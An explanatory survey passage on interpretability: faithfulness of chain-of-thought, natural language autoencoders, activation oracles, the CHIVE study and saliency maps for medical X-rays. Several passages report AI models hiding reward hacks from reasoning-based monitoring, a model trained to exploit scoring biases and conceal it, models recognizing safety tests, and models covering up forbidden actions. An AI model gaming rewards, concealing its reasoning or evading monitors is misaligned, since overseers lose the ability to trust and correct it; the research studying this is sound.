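A model could cheat on such a test by claiming that every cue influenced it. Hase and Potts therefore score the predictions with

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

where recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the second model identifies, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly clears. If it catches a quarter of the cue-driven answers and raises no false alarms, the score is √(0.25 × 1) = 0.5. If it blames the cue every time, specificity is zero and so is the score.

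Training raised this score by 35 points. It also worked better than explaining the test to the model or letting it reason for longer. Larger models were no more faithful before training but gained more from it. Because the gain on varied questions was so small and training didn't help with cues against an answer, the models may have learned to report a certain kind of cue more than to describe their reasons in general. Zaman and Srivastava had warned against this, and recommend training models to reveal influences that occur in real use instead of toy hints.

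Training can also accidentally make reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacks to the model's written reasoning. (A reward hack is a way to score well without doing the task as intended, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work.) According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

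Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was why the model stopped mentioning it. This was one small run and not part of any released model, but Baker and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025. When they penalized a model for reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to cheat while writing harmless-looking reasoning.

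Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Hase and Potts do train on the content of reasoning, but they reward it for helping the second model predict accurately. A model can avoid a penalty on incriminating words by leaving them out. Under their method, a model that leaves out a cue that changed its answer loses reward, because the omission makes the second model's prediction worse.

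## Translating internal activity into text

A chain of thought takes seconds to read but may leave out what drove the answer. An attribution graph can show steps the model never wrote down but takes hours to interpret. Several newer methods try to combine these advantages by using language models to describe a network's activity in words. A doctor could read such a description as easily as a model's own explanation of its answer, but it would be based on the model's activations.

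### Labels for neurons and features

The simplest method gives each neuron a fixed label. OpenAI automated this in 2023, using GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. OpenAI gave GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what they had in common. In a separate step, GPT-4 used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. A description scored well if the predictions rose and fell with the real activations, but most descriptions scored poorly.

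Even a good score can hide a gap. Take the neuron from the earlier example, which responds to both pregnancy and fractures:

| Subject of the text | Real activation | Prediction from "pregnancy" | Prediction from "pregnancy or a fracture" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Headache | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fracture | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

The label "pregnancy" has a correlation of 0.80 with the neuron's real activations, even though it leaves out fractures. Adding fractures raises the correlation only to 0.92. The correlation also doesn't measure what the neuron contributes to the output.

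Automatic labels have improved since 2023. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes recent work by Goodfire in which labels for neurons predicted their behavior, and notes that nobody knows whether this applies to commercial models with unpublished designs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons partly by their automatic descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

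### Asking questions about an activation

A fixed label describes a neuron across many texts, but a doctor wants to know what the model represented while reading one patient's record. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers train to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What language is this text in?" The researchers insert the activations into the oracle's input, where words would normally go, and add the question.

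Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. One common dataset uses activations from conversations in which an instruction determines what the assistant will do. For example, if a user has asked for a paradox about quantum mechanics, the oracle might have to describe how the assistant engages the user. Oracles do better if they are first trained on a more general task, such as reproducing the words that came just before an activation.

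*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports two faults in several oracles trained for the study. Rewording a question could raise or lower their scores by 10%. The oracles also gave confident answers that were made up. When the researchers asked one about a model's response to a request for help with bypassing electronic locks, it gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers used only one narrow dataset, which probably made both faults worse. But any question contains information that an oracle can use to produce a plausible answer. If a doctor asks whether the model considered preeclampsia and the oracle answers "yes", that answer may be based on the activations or only on the plausibility of the suggestion.

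### How a natural language autoencoder works

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, released in May 2026, describe an activation without a question. Like a sparse autoencoder, such a system compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is ordinary text. Two language models do the work. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training works as follows:

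1. Run the target model on a text and record its activation h at one token, in a layer somewhat past the middle.
2. Insert h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of one token. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, which sees neither h nor the original text. The reconstructor is another copy of the target model, cut off after the layer that h came from, and it outputs a rebuilt activation.
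4. Measure the squared distance between the rebuilt activation and h.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce that distance, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to small distances.

With AV for the verbalizer and AR for the reconstructor, the loss is

L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ], where z ~ AV(· | h)

and E means the average over many activations and descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

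FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Here h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The verbalizer starts as a plain copy of the target model, which has never received one of its own later activations as an input token, so at first it writes nonsense. The researchers start with ordinary supervised training. They give Claude Opus 4.5 a passage that breaks off at some token and ask it to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised that to between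 0.6 and 0.8 for the autoencoders in the study.

### Why an accurate reconstruction can come from false text

The loss doesn't measure whether the text is true. In the earlier example, the activations are (0, 1) for a headache and (0.6, 0.8) for a fracture. Suppose the verbalizer writes "fracture" for the headache activations and "headache" for the fracture activations, and the reconstructor learns the same swap. The reconstructor then rebuilds both sets of activations perfectly, even though both descriptions are false.

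The supervised stage makes such a complete swap unlikely, because both models start from the usual meanings of words, and a penalty during reinforcement learning keeps the verbalizer close to its starting point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order. These tests wouldn't detect the swap, though, because a paraphrase of "headache" still means a headache.

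False details are a more ordinary problem. For one text about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The reconstructor may be able to approximate the activation from the general subject alone, in which case a wrong title would barely affect the result. The supervised stage may also encourage such errors, because it trains the verbalizer to imitate another model's guesses about what the target model represents. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

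To study the false details, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the original texts. False claims were common, and they didn't become rarer as the reconstruction improved. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

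These figures all concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. A claim that the model suspects something can't be checked that way, and no one has measured an error rate for such claims. A better reconstruction score doesn't show that such claims are correct either. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 explained less of the variance than those for two smaller Claude models, yet its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained information known to be in the text. On one of the five, a classification test, reinforcement learning raised accuracy only from 83% to 86%.

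### Editing a description to change the output

If a description captures something that the target model uses, changing the description should change the model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line.

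The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction, Δ. They then added it to the target model's activation at the line break:

h → h + α ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the push. When the push was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the reconstructor's version of the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

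A direction built from the word "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had planned a rhyme. In another experiment that avoids this problem, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token made odd numbers much more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. This is better evidence that the description named a cause, but the behavior changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

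### Finding a fault in the training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case where the model replied in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

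The researchers suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English and left the answers in the original language. A model trained on these examples would learn to look for signs of the user's "real" language. The researchers searched the data and found such examples. The faulty data can be checked directly, so the finding doesn't depend on any sentence in the descriptions being true.

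It's less clear that they needed the autoencoder. Karvonen and colleagues described the behavior, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five hypotheses. Claude Opus 4.1 included the right one among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in six. For three other published cases, the right cause was among the first three guesses at least 80% of the time. The descriptions came from people who already knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Still, the comparison suggests that a list of guesses can be easy to get, and that it's harder to find out which guess is right.

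### Auditing a model with a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the autoencoder to an AI agent that investigates other models. The agent's target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study supposedly found that the models that score answers during training share 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes. The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so. To succeed, the agent had to discover that Haiku's odd habits all came from its beliefs about what the scoring models prefer.

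According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the autoencoder but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without the autoencoder. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found descriptions that connected it to known biases in scoring.

The agents still failed at least 85% of the time. The autoencoder helped them find what the habits had in common but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. The choice of layer also mattered, because text from autoencoders for a later layer never mentioned the scoring models. The autoencoder's value also depended on which training data the agents could search. When they had only the early data, which contained the invented study, plain search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. When they had all the data,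 they tended to search the later stages, where the study did not appear, and the autoencoder raised their success rate.

### Signs that a model recognizes a test

Anthropic most wants such tools for questions with no known answer, such as whether a model treats a safety test as a test without writing that it is being tested. Its researchers generated descriptions of the model's internal activity at 50 random tokens in each conversation and flagged the conversation if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and 16% of conversations in a test of destructive actions, where the model never mentioned being tested. They flagged under 1% of ordinary user conversations.

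As expected, rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same on all eleven tests where the researchers tried this, though some of the differences were small. But the rate also depends on the number of tokens sampled, and the method can miss obvious cases. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the method flagged fewer conversations than a plain reading of the model's output did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only to compare tests or conditions.

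The verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to describe every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### CHIVE: finding causes by editing prompts

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such tools help explain behavior that nobody planted. They built an automated system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which works as follows:

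1. Run the target model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and sample 30 responses to each.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flag any surprising behavior that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question that another model can use to detect the behavior in a single response.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways, sample 30 new responses each time and measure how often the behavior still occurs.
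4. Have a separate judge score how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one investigation, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short function, randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than max, then adds min. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returned 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed max and min to *a* and *b*, leaving the calculation unchanged, Gemma made the error in only one of 30 responses. The original names had led Gemma to give the range they suggested instead of the one the code produces.

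Karvonen and colleagues used the measured effects of the edits as the truth, rather than CHIVE's written explanations, many of which may be partly wrong or miss an important cause. Each test item is a claim that a certain edit would change the rate of a behavior by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims were hard to dismiss, because the agent had selected each one as promising enough to test.

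### No improvement over reading the conversation

The researchers then ran a counterfactual simulation test. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated the probability that a claim about it was true. In some runs, it could also make up to five requests to one of three tools: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder, or a sparse autoencoder with automatically labeled features.

None of the tools improved predictions about Gemma or the smaller Qwen3-8B. The score was the probability that the predictor rated a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, access to a tool changed the score by −0.012 to +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and no change was distinguishable from zero. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor, and after Claude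 Fable 5 spent a night tuning the prompts and settings for each tool.

The predictor made some use of the tools, which sometimes revealed something useful, such as an association the model had memorized, but about as often misled the predictor or missed the point. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behavior but almost never connected the two. Among claims whose edit changed the behavior, the autoencoder's text contained an explicit statement of cause only 0.6% of the time. For the code example, a description might mention the parameter names and a range of numbers, both of which the predictor could already see.

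The study leaves open whether other tools could do better. The predictor could not edit the prompt or change activations, because that would mean running the experiment it was supposed to predict. This excluded activation patching, the usual way to test a cause inside a network. The study also used publicly available versions of the tools, made for fairly small models. Nobody knows the best possible score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. But the test resembles how an investigator would use these tools.

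### Why the tools work better on altered models

In the audit with the planted motive, the auditor was looking for something that didn't belong. An Oxford study of scoring models has nothing to do with a request for an omelette recipe, so a mention of one in the descriptions is a strong clue. Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar case, in which researchers had trained a model to keep a word secret. An investigator could find the word by checking which concepts were active just before the model's reply and picking out any that were absent from the conversation.

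This strategy fails when the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt. The names max and min and the idea of a range all belong in the code, so nothing looks out of place, and the investigator still has to find out whether one caused the other. A hospital might have some success using such a tool to look for a supplier's hidden preference for one brand of drug, if the brand kept appearing in the tool's output for conversations that never mentioned it. The tool would be less useful for finding out which of a patient's recorded symptoms led to a recommendation.

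Even the success with altered models may depend on how researchers altered them. Narrow training leaves unusually clear traces in a network's activations, and Karvonen and colleagues cite work showing that results vary considerably with the training method. In the Haiku audit, both parts of the autoencoder started as copies of the altered model, so they had already learned about the invented study before their training began. An auditor of a real model could also start with copies of that model, but a motive that developed gradually over general training might be harder to find.

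### Training models to predict their own behavior

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own conversations, proposed an edit to the prompt, and trained them to predict whether the edit would change their behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 22,000 investigations by Claude Opus 4.6. They also trained the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on investigations it had carried out on itself, to rule out the possibility that a model improves only by learning from a stronger one.

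Both models became much better at predicting the effects of edits in new conversations, including simulated safety scenarios unlike the training data. They also became better at recognizing when a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, had changed their answer, though the training did not target hints. Hase and Potts's training had carried over much less. On the new conversations, the trained models came close to Claude Opus 4.8 but did not clearly beat it, even though Claude had only read the text.

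Training the models to write full explanations was less successful. The larger model correctly identified the hint as the cause 68% of the time, up from 59%, but the smaller one didn't improve. Explanations of other behavior helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently named specific edits that often didn't matter.

The researchers also tested whether a model has an advantage in learning about itself. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about their own behavior and on data about each other's. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. Mayne and colleagues had found a small advantage for self-explanations, but the other models they compared had not been trained on the target's behavior. Training those models on enough examples may remove the advantage, at least for models as small as Qwen3-8B and Llama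 3.1 8B.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has nevertheless focused more on reading activations. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier.

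One reason to translate internal activity into text is that written reasoning may be becoming a poorer guide to what models do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic wants to be able to find out why.

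The team considers translating activations into text one of the more tractable parts of this work, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. They can flag problems that don't show in a model's output, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

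## Explanations of medical AI compared with what the models use

In 2020, several research groups reported models that were very accurate at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained models in the same way and concluded that most of the models' performance came from shortcuts. They used heat maps to find possible shortcuts, then edited X-rays to test whether the models relied on them.

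### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

The shortcuts came from how researchers had assembled the data. The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 X-rays of other patients came from one US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the letter marking the patient's left or right side, therefore distinguished COVID-19 patients from the others.

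DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. They also trained models on a second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain. Both sets of models had AUCs above 0.99 on new X-rays from the sources they had trained on, but 0.76 and 0.70 when tested on the other dataset. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the models lost roughly half of their advantage over it.

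The heat maps came from a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, where COVID-19 shows, but they also highlighted side markers, printed arrows, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm.

To test the side markers, the researchers swapped them between a COVID-19 patient's X-ray and another patient's. The model's estimate that the second patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. The estimate for the COVID-19 patient fell but stayed above 98%, so the marker wasn't the only cue. Moving another patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, also raised the estimate, but it stayed below 1%.

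### What the heat maps missed

A heat map shows where a cue is but not what it is. If it highlights a lung, the model may have detected the cloudy patches of an infection or only the brightness of that area. DeGrave and colleagues therefore trained other networks to make X-rays of patients without COVID-19 look like X-rays of patients with it, and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the borders. The classifiers' predictions usually changed on the altered images. That result doesn't show which changes mattered, so the marker swap was still necessary.

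A heat map can't point to a cue that has no location, such as the contrast of a whole picture, just as LIME's patches couldn't explain the "retro" label on sepia photos. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) looked for shortcuts using models that each detect one kind. In COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, image sharpness and contrast helped to distinguish COVID-19 patients from others. Three datasets curated by medical professionals did not have this fault.

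Tests at another hospital can miss shortcuts too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as the ones in their training data, so a COVID-19 model could use either as a shortcut at both. The positioning of patients also differed in the same way in both datasets. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of disease. They didn't measure that share directly, but they ruled out some other explanations for the drop in performance. The drop was as large for simpler models and for models tested only on COVID-19 X-rays in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

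The problem also occurs outside COVID-19. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) describes a network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.931 on X-rays from both systems combined, but only 0.805 and 0.733 within each one, and 0.815 at a third. Ranking patients only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set. Much of the network's performance on that set could therefore have come from recognizing the hospital.

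### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings

Most studies of medical heat maps compare them with regions that radiologists have marked. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, on ten findings. Two radiologists marked the correct regions, and three others marked the same X-rays to show how well a person would do. The study measured how much the regions overlapped and how often the brightest point of the heat map fell inside the correct region (the hit rate).

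Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but on average its overlap was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% lower. It did worst on small or irregular findings such as lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% lower. The classifier was excellent at detecting devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the heat map's brightest point landed on the device only 35.7% of the time. Grad-CAM had higher overlap than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid).

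In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested eight methods of producing saliency maps. They compared the maps with marked regions, and checked whether the maps changed when the network's weights were randomized and stayed similar when the network was retrained or replaced with one of a different design. They recommend that anyone who needs to locate an abnormality train a model for that purpose instead of relying on a saliency map.

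Results since then have been mixed. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) found hit rates of 57.5% for a convolutional network (the type of image network Grad-CAM was designed for) and 38.1% for a transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps for three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted the right slice, and none pointed to the core of the lesion. By contrast, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a hit rate of 91% on 912 lung scans.

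In pathology, researchers often lack the markings needed for such a test. *A histopathology image–based computer-aided classification study for oral squamous cell carcinoma* (2026) shows heat maps for microscope images of mouth tissue, but its datasets record only whether each image contains cancer, not where. The study therefore couldn't measure how much the highlighted areas overlap with the cancer, and it warns against reading them as the boundaries of a tumor.

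### Why overlap doesn't establish faithfulness

Even a hit rate of 91% shows only that the heat map matches an expert's judgment of where the disease is, but the model may have used something else to reach its result.

Saporta and colleagues explain why a low overlap score is ambiguous. The model may be using a shortcut that the heat map correctly reveals, or it may be using signs of the disease while the heat map is wrong. In the second case, the heat map might lead a hospital to reject a good model.

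A high score is ambiguous too. The heart is in roughly the same place on every front-view X-ray, so a program that always highlighted that area would score well on enlarged hearts without using any information about the model. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) gives a more realistic example from a popular set of brain scans, in which models can predict the type of tumor from parts of the image outside the tumor. If developers train such a model to produce heat maps that stay inside the tumor, its overlap score will rise, but its predictions may still depend on the rest of the scan.

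*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) tested whether its own method, PACE, shows which parts of an X-ray a classifier uses. The test hid one small part of the X-ray at a time, recorded how much the classifier's score changed, and compared the results with PACE's map. The study concludes that PACE locates findings but doesn't explain the classifier, and it recommends an ordinary class activation map to readers who want an explanation.

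Overlap also can't be scored when a scan has no lesion to mark, though a doctor might well want to know why a model considered that scan healthy. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, most methods highlighted the lesion on a breast scan with cancer, but they highlighted different areas on a scan with no lesion.

### Hiding parts of the X-ray

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, used the same kind of test on vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. They divided each X-ray into a grid of 256 patches, replaced one patch at a time with gray, and recorded how far each change moved the model from its original answer. They then compared these effects with a heat map of the model's attention.

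For three versions of Google's MedGemma, the rank correlation between how much attention a patch received and how much it mattered was slightly negative, from −0.05 to −0.17, so the patches with the most attention tended to matter a little less than the others. In a second dataset, the correlation was close to zero, at about 0.06. Attention also did poorly at locating the disease. On average, 3.7% of the region marked by a radiologist received high attention, compared with 4.2% when the researchers moved the region to the wrong place.

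Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but this did not indicate a good explanation. The model gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when it received the question without the image. Hiding patches hardly affected it, so a heat map had almost nothing to explain. A doctor who saw a highlighted lung next to the answer could not tell that the answer hardly depended on the image.

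As with the earlier warning model, hiding one patch at a time will underestimate the effect of disease in both lungs if disease in either is enough for the diagnosis. The gray squares are also unlike the images the model was trained on, although the researchers report that other fillings didn't produce a positive correlation for MedGemma either. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the heat maps are unreliable than that any particular patch is unimportant.

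### Can a heat map warn of a mistake?

Hospitals may care more about whether a heat map helps them catch errors than whether it is faithful. Chapagai and colleagues trained two classifiers on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the models' positive findings were wrong, so a warning would have been useful.

The researchers tested whether heat maps that stayed on the chest were associated with correct findings. They divided the share of the highlighting inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. If 80% of the highlighting falls on a chest that fills half the image, the result is 1.6. Highlighting spread evenly across the image gives 1.

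At the NIH, this number was no better than guessing at telling the convolutional network's correct findings from its wrong ones. It scored 0.484, where 0.5 is guessing, while the model's own confidence scored 0.646. In Hanoi, the heat map scored 0.618 and confidence scored 0.685. Adding the heat map to an error detector based on confidence never raised the detector's score by more than about 0.01.

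For the convolutional network, an error detector tuned at the NIH got worse in Hanoi when it took the heat map into account. Among findings with similar confidence, those with more concentrated heat maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at the NIH but more likely to be right in Hanoi. Much of this difference arose because the network reported a different mix of findings in Hanoi, but a hospital installing the software would have the same problem.

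The measure is crude, since a heat map that stays within the chest can still highlight the wrong part of it. A radiologist who compares the highlighted spot with the X-ray might notice more. But the model's confidence is available for every prediction without a heat map.

### Written explanations for X-ray classifiers

Radiologists describe what they see in written reports, so an explanation in words may suit them better than a heat map. Developers usually produce one by training a language model on explanations taken from such reports. Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026) point out in *WeNLEX* that this teaches the language model to explain the diagnosis as a radiologist would, even when the classifier reached it differently. The method works worst when the classifier is wrong, because the radiologist's reasons then support a different diagnosis.

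WeNLEX uses the classifier itself during training:

1. The explanation generator receives the classifier's internal features and predictions for an X-ray and produces an explanation for each predicted diagnosis.
2. Another network turns each explanation into an artificial X-ray.
3. The classifier processes the artificial X-rays. Training rewards explanations that lead to similar internal features and the same diagnosis as the original.
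4. A separate part of the training keeps the explanations similar to a small set written by clinicians, with as few as five examples per diagnosis.

Rio-Torto and colleagues report that the resulting explanations are faithful and plausible. The design resembles a natural language autoencoder and has a similar weakness. If an explanation mentions fluid around the lung, the image generator may produce an artificial X-ray that shows fluid, and the classifier may then give the same diagnosis because of another feature that the generator usually draws with fluid.

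The two training goals can also conflict. If a COVID-19 classifier relies on the side marker, a faithful explanation would have to mention the marker. Clinicians' explanations never do, so the fourth step discourages mentioning it. The method would therefore probably do worst on the faults developers most need to find.

### Removing the reasons that a language model gives

Doctors can also ask a general language model about a case and get both an answer and reasons. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested such reasons on six models, including GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma and a version of DeepSeek-R1. The models answered 150 questions from a US medical licensing exam and listed the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The score for a question is

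number of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer / number of cited concepts

Only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. (The six models' scores average 25%, so the figure depends on how it is averaged.) The score was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for wrong ones (0.398). Models that agreed on an answer gave different reasons for it. On average, two models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8%.

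Bolla and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible medical language. That may be true, but their test doesn't establish it.

#### The newborn with a heart defect

In the paper's main example, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother took lithium early in the pregnancy and had a history of alcohol abuse. GPT-4o-mini was asked what further tests were most likely to find. It chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, reasoning that the girl had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition that can affect the face, heart and parathyroid glands.

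| Concept the model cited | Answer after removing it |
|---|---|
| Abnormal facial features | Unchanged |
| Heart defect | Changed |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Changed |

The score is 3/5, or 0.60, and the paper calls the two unchanged concepts rationalizations made up afterwards.

Several of these results are hard to interpret. DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands are the model's conclusions, and the paper's summary of the case mentions neither, so it isn't clear what there was to remove. The mother's lithium use points toward a different option, a heart valve defect. A careful doctor might mention the lithium use as something they had considered and rejected, but removing it shouldn't change the model's answer, because it is evidence against that answer.

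The researchers may not have removed all the facial features either. They deleted the small jaw and cleft palate, but one of their paraphrases of the question also mentions low-set ears. If the original question did too, the model could still have used that facial sign.

#### When rewording also changes the answer

A model may change its answer because of the new wording and not because of the missing concept. In the newborn's case, one of three paraphrases that kept all the clinical details led GPT-4o-mini to choose a different option. The study measured this for every model, and the results can serve as a rough baseline:

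| Model | Answers changed by removing a concept | Answers changed by rewording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 14% |

For three of the six models, removing a supposedly important concept changed the answer no more often than rewording the question did. The comparison is inexact because rewording alters more of the text. A better control would be to remove a detail of similar length that the model hadn't cited. Still, some of the concepts probably passed the test by chance.

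This may also explain why wrong answers scored higher. An uncertain model is more likely to be wrong and more likely to change its answer after any edit. The study's other results fit this explanation, since scores were higher on difficult questions and on questions where the model's answer varied between runs. A doctor therefore shouldn't take a high score as a sign of better reasoning.

#### When either of two findings is enough

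A low score doesn't prove that the reasons were invented. Suppose a model diagnoses heart failure if the patient has either fluid in the lungs or a weakly pumping heart, and it correctly cites both as its reasons. Another model gives the same two reasons but ignores both findings and makes the diagnosis whenever the record lists a certain heart drug.

| Removed from the record | Model that uses the two findings | Model that uses the drug |
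|---|---|---|
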